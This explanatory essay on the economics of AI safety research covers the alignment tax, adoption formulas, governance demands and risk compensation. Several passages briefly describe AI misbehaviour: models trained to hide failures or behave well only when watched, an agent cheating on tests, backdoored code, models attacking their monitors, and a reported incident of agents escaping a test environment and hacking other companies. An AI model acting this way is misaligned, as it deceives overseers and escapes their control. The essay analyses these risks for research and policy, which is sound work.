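*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when safety and capability interfere. A model represents ideas as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as directions in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction and capability to a set of others. If θ is the angle between the safety direction and the nearest capability direction, the tax rate is cos²θ. At 90 degrees the rate is 0, so developers can change safety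 without disturbing capability. At 60 degrees it is 0.25, and when the directions coincide it is 1.

This rate is a square, so it can't be negative. It measures only how much safety and capability overlap, and can't show when a safety method improves capability. Young also finds that part of the tax shrinks as models get larger, while the rest depends on the structure of the data and remains. On this account, a safety method may reduce capability very little in large models without ever improving it.

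### Methods that hide failures

A company can count only the failures it notices. One commenter on AE Studio's post argued that RLHF teaches models to avoid actions that people recognise as bad, so the models look well aligned to anyone who judges them by those actions. If the training also hides problems that later cause a disaster, it does enormous harm, even if the models sell well.

AE Studio replied that RLHF doesn't seem to make current models less aligned, since without it they would be more willing to tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or a bomb. It agreed that RLHF is far from perfect and probably won't work on much more capable systems. Both sides have a point, because a method can prevent much misuse today and still make another problem harder to find.

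Customers may even prefer the more dangerous product. Another commenter imagined an unaligned model that writes professional-looking code, sometimes with a backdoor, and an aligned model that writes clumsier but safe code. A customer who can't find the backdoor will buy the unaligned model and conclude that alignment makes models much worse at coding.

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* made a related argument against Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger. Decker expects alignment to happen by default, with engineers fixing each problem they find, just as they have made aeroplanes safer. The reply describes a hypothetical prisoner whose captors beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon behaves perfectly, but the captors would be foolish to assume that he will obey them once he is stronger than they are.

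Repairing a crack in an aeroplane wing removes the flaw, but punishing a prisoner might only teach him when it is safe to disobey. It isn't clear how far AI models resemble the prisoner. Astral Codex Ten places them between aeroplanes and people, and acknowledges research suggesting that bad behaviour learned on some kinds of training task doesn't immediately spread to other situations. Researchers can't settle the question with sales figures, because a model that has learned good values and one that has learned to avoid getting caught may please customers equally, so they need tests that can tell the two apart.

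### Making safe and dangerous AI cheaper together

Even a method that works as intended can help dangerous projects as much as safe ones. A commenter gave the example of spam. A website can use RLHF to train a model that finds and removes spam accounts, and a spammer can use it to train a model whose messages seem human. The commenter thought the spammer had the easier job. If so, a better training method could improve both models and still leave the website with more spam.

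AE Studio argues that the most valuable methods would replace less safe ways of getting the same capability. Suppose a company can improve its coding agent either by rewarding it for explaining each step truthfully or by rewarding it when its code passes a set of tests. The second method may also teach the agent to cheat on the tests. If the first method is cheaper and the company uses it instead, the agent will probably be safer. But if using both methods improves the agent more than either does alone, a company indifferent to safety will use both, and its more capable agent may still learn to cheat.

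## The case for developing costly methods before anyone demands them

Some safety measures will probably never pay for themselves. For example, running a second program to check every answer for signs of danger adds to a company's computing bill, and a rival that doesn't run one can charge less. The argument for developing such measures anyway is that a company's safety budget can grow much faster than researchers can develop new methods. If a method takes six years to develop and a new law gives companies one year to comply, work on the method has to start five years before the law passes.

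Attitudes can change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of faster AI development, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

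### How early research makes a demand harder to refuse

Critch thinks early research can also help create the demand. In his account, a researcher anticipates a governance demand that will arise over the next 10 to 30 years, such as a demand that AI should be fair or that it shouldn't lead to human extinction. She looks for technical methods that would meet it and publishes partial solutions. Legislators and professional bodies usually want a standard to look achievable before they impose it, so her results make the standard easier to defend. Critch calls this "legitimizing" the demand. When the demand comes, companies can adopt and improve these methods.

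Research progress matters because companies can claim that a demand is impossible to meet. If the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away, large companies can easily keep saying so, whether or not they mean to mislead anyone. The claim is harder to maintain if the algorithms are one year away, and harder still if they already exist, although Critch accepts that companies could go on making it. The first company to meet the demand gives everyone else evidence that it is possible, and may have to contradict its competitors to do so.

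This gives researchers a reason to oversell their work. Suppose a method catches 60% of dangerous answers. A law might pass sooner if the method's inventors claimed to have solved the problem. Critch opposes such exaggeration even when it would make a demand look more legitimate, because it would make it harder for people to tell which demands are feasible.

Critch considers this the most important kind of work a computer scientist can do for existential safety, and that view partly explains his scores. He thought that research on fairness and interpretability met existing demands, and that computational social choice would meet a future one.

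Rohin Shah used the same argument to defend two of the fields that Critch scored lowest. In a comment on Critch's survey, Shah predicted that most governance demands would ask companies to give their systems some loosely defined property, such as fairness. Researchers would then have to work out which behaviour has the property, train systems towards that behaviour, which is close to preference learning, and make sure that it continues in unfamiliar situations, which is robustness. Shah expected this combination to work within a decade for demands such as a requirement that chatbots almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. If he is right, general methods that companies develop for profit could also help meet demands that nobody has made yet.

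### A law, a crisis or an agreement

A law is the most direct way to get companies to use a costly method, because no company it covers can undercut the others by not paying for it. But showing that the method works may not be enough to get such a law passed. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that regulators find it much easier to require what AI developers already do than what none of them does. He also found that policymakers care a great deal about not slowing the industry down, though he doesn't assume this will last.

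Karnofsky's experience suggests that Critch's mechanism often needs a willing company as well as a published method. If one company ran the answer check on a tenth of its traffic for a year, officials would have much better evidence that others could run it too. Karnofsky hoped from the start that regulators would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum if political will became strong.

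A crisis can create that political will, but people need to have proposals ready. *The AI Safety community* applies a model by the political scientist John Kingdon to "warning shots", incidents that make a hidden danger feel real. A warning shot mostly changes how people see the problem, and governments will still do little unless credible proposals already exist and enough officials, institutions and members of the public support them. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* therefore suggests drafting regulation that has no chance today but might have one after an incident. gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, adds that proposals should be technically credible, short enough to serve as a starting point for negotiation, and familiar to the relevant officials before the crisis. This advice is about policy, but a proposal can hardly be technically credible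 if it relies on an untested method.

The warning may not be clear, however. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, predicts that it won't be, and argues that any warning will help more if people start preparing now. Anthropic's experience supports the prediction. In May 2025, the company activated stronger protections against the misuse of its models for weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A government that waits for proof could remain uncertain about the risk for a long time.

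One option is to decide in advance what will trigger a response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how China is extending its emergency framework to advanced AI. The framework covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, but the first two phases still lacked concrete mechanisms for AI. The paper suggests borrowing from companies' safety policies, under which developers test for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model and plan protections for each level of danger. A test result can then create demand for a costly method before anyone gets hurt.

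Competitors might also agree to pay the same costs, so that none of them loses customers by being careful. Anthropic makes a conditional promise of this kind in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their level of protection, delaying its own models if necessary. It also promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay, if a competitor introduces a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. A costly method could therefore spread from one company to another without a law requiring it.

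Anthropic won't unilaterally commit to everything it recommends for the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the previous policy presented some of these recommendations as commitments that didn't depend on competitors. Anthropic says it changed this because if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Even if the three leading companies agreed to be cautious, their caution would still put them at a disadvantage if a fourth could overtake them.

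The companies would also need ways to check that everyone was keeping the agreement. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies wrote in an open letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools (Fortune, 2026). The letter had 1,224 signatories, who, as Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, similarly told Canadian MPs that the political will for such an agreement was absent, but that countries should build the capability so that they have the option (openparliament.ca). No customer will pay a company to prove to its rivals that it has stopped training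 a model, so the market won't fund this research.

### What a company needs before it can use a method

A method can have excellent published results and still be years away from use. Suppose a law requires companies to check every answer for help with making weapons. Researchers need to have tested the check on current models, because a filter that worked on a 2022 chatbot may miss a plan that an agent carries out in fifty harmless-looking steps. Companies and officials also need to know how much the check costs and how often it blocks harmless requests. If tests show that it adds 3% to the computing bill and wrongly blocks one harmless request in 2,000, they can argue about whether that is acceptable. Without such figures, nobody can refute a company that says the cost would be ruinous.

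Then somebody has to make the method work in a product. Karnofsky describes what this involved for Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that guard against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Staff had to connect the classifiers to the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and inexpensive to run, and update those systems as the classifiers changed. They also had to handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers to exempt, and make sure that partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same checks. Many of the people they needed help from had other priorities.

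That was at a company that wanted the classifiers. A reluctant one may do only what the law literally requires. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* therefore recommends paying more attention to techniques that work even when the company using them isn't sincerely trying to make them succeed. This is one reason Redwood is interested in AI control, which aims to prevent a disaster even if an AI system is working against its developers. Outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than alignment. For example, an auditor can hire people to attack an answer check and count how many dangerous answers get through, but she can't count a model's bad intentions in a comparable way.

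### Unjust and useless demands

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected that Critch seemed to favour governance demands in general, although many would be unjust and do little to prevent extinction. Established companies can influence a regulator into writing rules that are lenient on them and too strict for new competitors. People who don't understand an activity, and don't care about its legitimate uses, can also regulate it badly. Filan thought most people would see an example of this in either the abortion laws of many conservative US states or the gun laws of many liberal ones.

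They also disagreed about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Critch had praised it, despite its flaws, for giving humanity, at least in Europe, a bargaining position over how technology companies use data. Filan replied that the EU isn't the same as the people of Europe, and that its rules may not serve their interests. But he thought letting more people make demands of AI companies would probably reduce the risk of extinction, since nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may be less biased about how dangerous a company's technology is.

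Critch answered that the GDPR was valuable because it started a process in which governments decide what companies' systems may do with information about people. He valued fairness research for a similar reason, even though researchers hadn't settled on the best definition of fairness. But he accepted Filan's conclusion that researchers should work on demands that are legitimate, and shouldn't assume that most are.

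That conclusion makes the researcher's job harder, because she has to judge what a government would do with her method as well as whether it works. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas could also stop it from criticising a president, and she can't choose who uses the filter once she has published it.

Well-meant demands for safety can also fail to reduce risk. Redwood Research argues that a company under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will try to satisfy them, even though they may be poorly informed about what reduces the risk. The company may then spend money on "safety theater", measures that look reassuring but don't make anyone safer. In principle, a government could avoid this by setting a maximum risk of an AI takeover and letting companies find the cheapest way to stay below it. Redwood Research thinks this is unlikely because it expects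 the real risk to be so high that a government that understood it would take much more drastic action. Governments are more likely to require specific measures, which gives researchers a reason to make the effective ones easy to explain and verify before officials choose.

### Whether the research could wait

A method built for today's systems may not fit the systems in use when the demand comes. Someone who starts 20 years early has more time than someone who starts two years early, but knows much less about the systems she is trying to make safe. Karnofsky warns that some of the most important risks may not appear until AI is highly advanced, which makes them hard to study beforehand. Anthropic used to list specific controls for future levels of capability, but found the lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to show about the risk. Shah's general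 methods partly address this problem, because a better way to train a model towards a loosely defined property could be useful for many kinds of model.

Companies might also invent the methods they need once they have a reason to. Karnofsky says researchers at Anthropic prioritized its Constitutional Classifiers, the method behind its weapons filters, largely because the company's own policy had already created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

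Security against the best-resourced governments is much harder. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would have to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers once they reached certain capabilities, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting model use so severely that the effect would be similar. He cites the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that the highest level of security it defined wasn't yet possible. Anthropic now plans "moonshot" research projects on security.

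Early work therefore saves the most time on problems that money can't solve quickly. Developers can put off building a filter that takes six months until a customer or a law requires it, but they may not be able to do the same with a new kind of secure hardware. AI could change this by greatly speeding up safety research. Karnofsky considers that possible, but he also sees a real chance that researchers will still understand the risks poorly when they need to act.

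### False comfort from unfinished methods

A collection of unused methods could make people less careful. A company might continue with a dangerous project because a published method could make it safe later, even if nobody has tried that method on a system of that size. Karnofsky experienced a similar problem inside Anthropic, whose old policy could have forced it to stop or slow down if it found that a model had crossed certain thresholds. He says there was enormous pressure to conclude that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its protections would be strong enough in time, although he doesn't think this led to unreasonable decisions.

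Researchers can reduce this danger by publishing their methods' limits. If an answer check works on chatbots but misses 40% of dangerous answers from agents, and nobody has tested it against a model that is trying to deceive it, the paper should report both limits alongside the chatbot result. Reporting them makes the method less persuasive to a legislator who wants a finished solution, but it also makes it harder for a company to use the check to justify releasing a model that the check can't yet handle.

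## How adoption and replaceability combine in a worked calculation

A researcher choosing between a profitable method and a costly one has to weigh two facts against each other. Companies are more likely to use the profitable method, but they are also more likely to develop it without her. A simple formula puts both on the same scale:

value = s × (P1 − P0) − h

Here s is the risk that the method removes if it is in use when it matters. P1 is the chance that it is in use then if she does the research, and P0 is the chance if she doesn't. h is any harm that the research does by speeding up AI development.

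Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a method would reduce this to 18% if companies were using it at the time, so s is 2 percentage points. If the research raises the chance that companies use the method from 0.3 to 0.8, it reduces the risk by an average of 2 × 0.5 = 1 percentage point, minus h.

### What goes into each term

The size of s depends on how dangerous AI is as well as on how good the method is. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that moves some computing from serving customers to safety research. The same research budget lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, a fall of 24 points, but lowers a 25% chance to 14%, a fall of 11 points. These percentages describe an assumed scenario and aren't forecasts, but two people who agree about a method could easily disagree this much about s.

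A method can also stop working before the dangerous moment. A commenter on Redwood Research's post about safety budgets worried that AI systems will become good enough at hacking to defeat many cheap monitoring techniques, since monitors are software that a model can attack. If a company responds to a safer model by releasing a more capable one sooner, s is only the reduction that remains after accounting for the earlier release.

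P1 has to include the possibility that the research fails. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of success. If it succeeds, companies have a 90% chance of using the result. If it fails, they still have a 15% chance of getting the method from someone else. Then P1 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60.

Replaceability affects P0, and the size of the effect depends on timing. If a rival team would publish the same method three months later, the research matters only if the dangerous moment falls within those three months. If that moment is equally likely in any month of the next five years, the chance of this is 3/60, so P1 − P0 is at most 0.05.

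The harm h can come from the safety work itself. According to *When is AI safety research harmful*, teaching a system what people value from examples might require it to have a very good model of human psychology. Such a model would also make the system better at many other things, including manipulating people. As with adoption, only the difference the research makes counts. If companies would have made the same advance a month later, the research has brought it forward by only a month.

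### Four invented cases

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the terms interact. All four cases assume that h is 0.

| Method | s (points) | P1 | P0 | Value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and obvious | 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Profitable but overlooked | 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Cheap but unprofitable | 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Costly | 6 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

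Critch's argument for leaving profitable work to companies depends on such work resembling the obvious case, where almost every company uses the method but nearly all of them would have used it anyway. A little harm also matters most in this case, since the research does more harm than good if h is above 0.1.

AE Studio hopes to find methods like the overlooked one. Companies are slightly less likely to use it than the obvious method, but the research is worth eight times as much because P0 is much lower. Someone who agrees with AE Studio about adoption and with Critch about what companies will do for themselves could therefore settle the question by estimating how likely a particular profitable method is to go unnoticed.

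The cheap but unprofitable method has the highest value of the four, though its lead is too small to mean much. If P0 for the overlooked method were 0.40 instead of 0.50, that method would be worth 1.0 and come first.

The costly method removes three times as much risk as any of the others, but companies probably won't use it. At the current values of P1 and P0, it would have to remove more than 11 points of risk to beat the cheap method. People who want costly methods ready in advance don't usually dispute this, but they expect P1 to change.

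### What determines P0

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the obvious case a more formal basis. It models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot for their customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency pays for extra safety training until more training would cost more than it saves.

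In the model, each firm wants a fixed total amount of useful safety data and buys whatever the supplier hasn't already provided. If an agency wants 100 units, it buys 60 when the supplier provides 40, and 30 when the supplier provides 70. The total stays at 100 unless the supplier alone provides more. An outside researcher who gave the agency 30 units for free would likewise save it money without making its chatbot safer.

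She could do more by making the data cheaper to produce. The total amount of data a firm wants is proportional to (1/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the cost of a unit of data and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the data increases. If β is 1, cutting the cost to a quarter doubles the total from 100 units to 200.

Tsoy also finds a reason a profitable method might go undeveloped even if everyone knows about it. The supplier's safety training benefits every firm that uses its model, but the supplier negotiates fees with each firm and collects only part of the gain. So it may invest too little, even when the firms together would be willing to pay for more. An outsider could find a low P0 in such a case without noticing anything the companies' engineers had missed.

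The model covers errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, such as toxic language and bad advice. It excludes catastrophic risks, which seriously limits its use for judging research on them. A travel agency pays for safety because it bears the cost of accidents, unlike the driver in Critch's comparison with pollution.

*Technical and social approaches to AI safety* measures a system's safety by the share of its output that the user gets, with the rest going to ends the user didn't choose. Suppose a careless system produces 100 units for a given price, and the user keeps 70 of them. A safer system produces only 80 for the same price, but the user keeps 95% of those, or 76 units. A selfish user will choose the safer system. But if the careless system delivered all 100 units to its user and harmed strangers instead, the same user would choose the careless one.

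The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of systems used to create intimate images of people without their consent. The victims bear the harm, so companies may invest too little in preventing it. This lowers P0 for a researcher working on such harms, because companies are unlikely to develop the method without her. But competition also lowers P1, because it makes companies reluctant to pay for the method once she has finished it.

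### How likely a crisis has to be

Suppose a crisis makes companies or governments much more willing to pay for the costly method. P1 rises from 0.10 to 0.40. P0 rises too, from 0.02 to 0.05, because some companies would now try to develop the method themselves. The research is then worth 6 × 0.35 = 2.1 points, more than twice as much as research on the cheap method.

The researcher doesn't know in advance whether the crisis will happen. If its probability is p, the costly method is worth 2.1p + 0.48(1 − p) on average. That equals the cheap method's 0.9 when p = 0.42/1.62, or about 0.26. So she should choose the costly method if the crisis is more than about 26% likely, and the cheap one if it is less likely.

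This assumes that the crisis doesn't affect the cheap method. If the crisis raised the value of research on the cheap method to 1.2, because companies became more willing to use it too, the break-even probability would be about 32%. If companies responded by quickly developing the cheap method themselves, lowering the value of her research on it to 0.6, the break-even probability would be about 22%.

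The result is much more sensitive to how fast companies could develop the costly method after a crisis. If P0 rose to 0.30 instead of 0.05, the research would be worth only 6 × 0.10 = 0.6 points even in a crisis, so the costly method would not overtake the cheap one however likely the crisis was. The same is true whenever P0 in a crisis is 0.25 or more, as it might be for a filter that a company could build in six months.

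A crisis counts towards p only if it comes late enough for the method to be ready and early enough for companies to install it before the catastrophe. A researcher who thinks a crisis is 50% likely, and that half of the possible crises would come at the right time, should use 25% for p. With the original numbers, that is just below the break-even point.

### Why the sign of the tax isn't in the formula

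The formula has no term for the alignment tax, which affects a method's value by changing the chance that companies use it, with or without the research. The tax can also affect h, since some methods make a system more profitable by making it more capable. A negative tax usually raises both P1 and P0, so a researcher can't use it alone to decide whether to work on a method.

P0 depends heavily on whether the method was profitable before she started. If it was, companies had a reason to develop it, and P0 is probably high. If her research is what makes it profitable, P0 refers to a world in which the method is still expensive and hardly anyone uses it, as with solar panels before researchers made them cheap.

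The costly method from earlier has an s of 6 and a P0 of 0.02. If a project has a 10% chance of making it profitable, which would raise its chance of being in use to 0.95, and has no effect if it fails, the project is worth 6 × 0.1 × 0.93, or about 0.56 points. If success would instead leave a tax of 1% and a 0.85 chance of use, the project is still worth about 0.50 points. Nearly all of the value comes from reducing the tax to 1%, and getting it below zero adds only about 0.06 points.

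Whether the tax is above zero does matter for a company that is indifferent to safety, because it won't accept a tax of even 1%. If most of the danger comes from companies like that, a researcher should care much more about whether the tax is above zero than she should if most companies would accept a small one.

### The safety budget

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research addresses much the same problem with a different model, the safety–usefulness model. In it, a developer spends its safety budget on the measures that remove the most risk per unit spent. The developer can become safer through better methods, which remove more risk per unit, or through a larger budget, which covers more methods. This resembles Christiano's distinction between reducing the alignment tax and paying it.

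Suppose the company's budget is 10 units and a method costs 12, so the company won't use it. If research cuts the cost to 6, the company can use the method and still have 4 units for something else. A campaign that raised the budget from 10 to 12 would also get the method used, but would leave nothing over.

The same research might have achieved nothing at a company with a budget of 5, which couldn't afford the method at either price. A company with a budget of 15 would have used the method at the original price, so the research would have saved it 6 units. If the budget is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15, the research raises the chance that the company can afford the method from 0.3 to 0.9. If the company will use any method it can afford and nobody else would have cut the cost, P0 is 0.3 and P1 is 0.9.

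A company can also reduce the cost by applying the method in fewer places. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* suggests using very expensive, very safe AI agents only for the small fraction of tasks that could cause a catastrophe. If a safe agent costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one and does 0.1% of the work, the total cost is 0.999 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099 times the original. This 9.9% tax just fits a budget of 10 units if each unit is 1% of the company's computing.

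The company has to know which tasks those are. The post suggests starting with obvious ones, such as developing new frontier models, and confining the dangerous steps to a few places, as firms do when they limit bank account access to a few employees. Suppose this captures 80% of the benefit of the costly method in the table and raises the chance of use from 0.10 to 0.40. The value becomes 4.8 × 0.38, or about 1.8 points, without any crisis. But if the risk is spread over millions of ordinary tasks, as the post accepts it might be, most of the benefit disappears.

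### When a profitable method enlarges the budget

A method with a negative tax earns money without using any of the budget. If it earns 3 units, a company with a budget of 10 could spend 13 on other safety measures and be no worse off than before, which would cover the method that costs 12. If the company keeps the 3 units as profit instead, it still can't afford that method.

Shlegeris gives one reason to expect some of the gain to go to safety. He imagines a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the safety researcher's beliefs and values but has to keep developing AI because, say, a dangerous competitor is a year behind. If each gain in capability is worth less to this developer than the last, becoming more capable makes it willing to give up more for safety. He thinks the effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to competitors through products, new hires, conversations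 and hacking, which leaves the developer with little more of a lead than it started with.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* reaches a compatible result for competing developers. In its model, safety tends to be higher when one developer has an overwhelming advantage, and lower when competitors are evenly matched. A careful company that keeps a profitable method to itself may therefore be able to spend more on safety. If every company has the method, they may compete away the gain through lower prices or more capable models. A researcher who wants her work to spread thus faces a tradeoff, because publishing it gets the method into more systems but may do less for any one company's budget.

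The result also depends on how a company sets its safety budget. A company that always uses 5% of its computing for safety will use more as its computing grows. In Gan's scenario, that amount would double every six months, along with the company's total computing. OpenAI instead pledged a fixed amount in 2023, which was 20% of the computing it had secured by then, to be used over four years for aligning superintelligence. The terms of that pledge would not have increased the amount if a safety method had later made the company richer.

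Employees might be able to persuade a company to spend the gain on safety. Suppose the managers have agreed to safety measures that cost up to 10 units overall, and an employee finds a method that earns 3. She can argue that the company should now accept other measures costing up to 13 units. Her case is good if the company would otherwise have missed the method. If the product team was about to introduce it anyway, the company would have earned those 3 units without her, and the managers have no reason to spend them on safety.

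### When companies are trying to satisfy someone else

The model works best for the rushed reasonable developer. Better methods clearly help such a company, but pressing it to spend more on safety could be a mistake. It has already weighed the danger from its own systems against the danger of letting its competitor catch up, and by assumption it weighed them as the researcher would.

It also works for some companies that care much less about catastrophe than the researcher does. Shlegeris's clearest example is a group of employees who can threaten to quit. If the company will make concessions up to a fixed cost, and the employees choose the concessions, they will pick those that remove the most risk for that cost. Because they work there, they can also see whether the company makes the concessions it promised.

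The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, and companies can then end up paying for safety theater. For example, outside risk assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience, so the company will focus on the same things. If legislators require specific measures, companies can lobby to change which ones are required. Shlegeris thinks such cases may well be more important than the simple bargain with employees.

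Suppose a company with a budget of 10 can choose between a monitoring system that costs 6 and removes 3 points of risk, and a public report that costs 2 and removes almost none. If the report satisfies its critics, the company will publish the report and keep the other 8. Halving the cost of the monitoring system to 3 would double the risk it removes per unit spent, but the company would still choose the report. A simple test that showed critics whether the company was monitoring its agents might do more, because they could then demand monitoring.

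Shlegeris therefore recommends judging methods in these cases by political feasibility, meaning how much effort it would take to get companies to adopt them. Cost affects this, but it can matter less than whether the demand is easy to understand, which groups happen to like it and whether outsiders can check that a company has complied. The formula still applies, since P1 is the chance that a company uses the method, whatever its reason. But a researcher can no longer estimate P1 by comparing the method's cost with a budget.

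He still expects that a few people inside AI companies could prevent much of the risk by quietly introducing cheap techniques. But he is less enthusiastic about relying on them than when he first proposed the idea, and relatively more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices.

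## Whether better safety methods make systems safer or only bring release forward

A company can adopt a safety method and leave the public no safer if it responds by releasing its next system sooner or building a more dangerous one. In the formula value = s × (P1 − P0) − h, P1 would be high, but s, the risk that the method removes, would be close to zero. Critch and Christiano argued about this in the comments on Critch's survey of research areas. Critch had given robustness research a low score partly because he expected companies to use it mostly to deploy AI products faster.

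### Two rules for choosing a release date

Christiano suspected that Critch was assuming companies release a technology as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level. Critch replied that he more or less was. He thinks reliability dominates real release decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. On this view, robustness research mostly brings a system's release forward a bit and does little to make the system more reliable at release.

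Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. He gave the example of a company that releases a system once its reliability and speed add up to a set total. If researchers make reliability easier to achieve, this company releases a system that is more reliable and somewhat slower.

A numerical example shows the difference, using capability in place of speed. Suppose a system gains one point of reliability and one point of capability every quarter, starting from zero. Critch's company releases it when reliability reaches 8, which takes eight quarters. Christiano's company releases it when the two scores add up to 16, which also takes eight quarters. Now suppose researchers publish a free method that adds two points of reliability.

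| Case | Quarters until release | Reliability | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, without the method | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Critch's rule, with the method | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Christiano's rule, with the method | 7 | 9 | 7 |

Critch's company uses the whole two-point gain in reliability to release two quarters earlier, so its system is as reliable as it would have been without the gain. Christiano's company uses one point to release one quarter earlier and keeps the other as extra reliability.

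The two rules differ only in the weight, w, that a company puts on reliability, with the rest going to capability. Critch's rule is w = 1 and Christiano's is w = 0.5. Suppose a company releases its system when the weighted average reaches 8. With the new method, it releases after 8 − 2w quarters, with a reliability of 10 − 2w. If reliability is dominant but not the only criterion, with w = 0.9, the company releases after 6.2 quarters with a reliability of 8.2. A company that ignores reliability (w = 0) still releases after eight quarters, but its system's reliability is now 10. So the method raises reliability most at the companies that care least about it, as long as it is cheap enough for them to use.

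### What an earlier release costs

If Critch is right, a lot depends on whether the fixed level is high enough. A commenter called Nisan said Critch's view would be convincing if products that pass a company's internal review and don't immediately cause lawsuits were aligned well enough not to end the world, but doubted they would be.

Nisan also suggested that better alignment methods, like the early research Critch favours, could help people demand a higher level. If the two-point method in the example led a regulator to require a reliability of 10, Critch's company would again release after eight quarters, and the public would get the full two points of added reliability.

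The harm from losing time is harder to estimate. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan also assumes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. At that speed, slowing research enough to add one month lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe to about 73%.

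The extra month helps because safety researchers keep learning while capability advances more slowly. If they learned nothing, slower progress would only increase the risk, because people would be exposed to dangerous systems for longer. But Gan's months are months of development, so moving a sale forward by a month matters less if the company trains its most dangerous system and uses it internally long before selling it.

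### Spending the gain on capability

A company could also keep its release date and use a safety method to build something more capable, and therefore more dangerous. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation.

*Notes on risk compensation* describes the simplest case, a single company with no rivals. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and the company then chooses its system's capability, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so capability lowers it and safety work raises it. The company's payoff is C + k if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is one, where k is how strongly the company prefers having no AI to a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is smaller than k.

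If k = 1 and S = 2, the company chooses C = 1, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 61%. If outsiders then double their safety work to S = 4, the company raises C to 3 and the chance falls to 47%. It would have risen to 78% if the company had kept C at 1. If k were 0, the chance would be 37% however much safety work anyone did.

The company gains by its own standards, since its expected payoff rises from about 1.2 to 1.9. A researcher with the same values, like the one who agrees with Redwood Research's "rushed reasonable developer", should welcome the change even though it makes a catastrophe more likely. She should object if she cares more than the company does about the people who would be harmed, or thinks the company has underestimated the danger. One commenter on the post suspected that safety researchers and company leaders differ mainly in their beliefs about the risk,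 and less in how they value safety and capability.

The company's beliefs about a method matter as much as how well the method works. Suppose the new work raises S from 2 to only 3, but the company thinks it has reached 4. It chooses C = 3, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to 37%. A method that works better than the company realises has the opposite effect, because the company doesn't take extra risks to match. Similarly, under Critch's rule, a method that makes a system more reliable only in situations that the company's tests leave out can't bring the release forward, so users get all of the benefit.

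### Companies that are already going as fast as they can

These results hold only if the company is holding back. If it is already building the most capable system it can, it cannot use the safety gain to build a more capable one. Another commenter on the post saw little such restraint and thought there might never be much, in which case safety work is simply good. The post's author agreed that companies were not holding back much at the time, but saw a good chance that they would once AI offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

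Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe reached a similar condition in a 2022 model of competing companies. In their model, if a company accepts more risk and avoids a disaster, it can expect a more capable system and so a better chance of beating its rivals. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. Several years later, the systems on the market are as risky as before because each company has used the breakthrough to compete harder.

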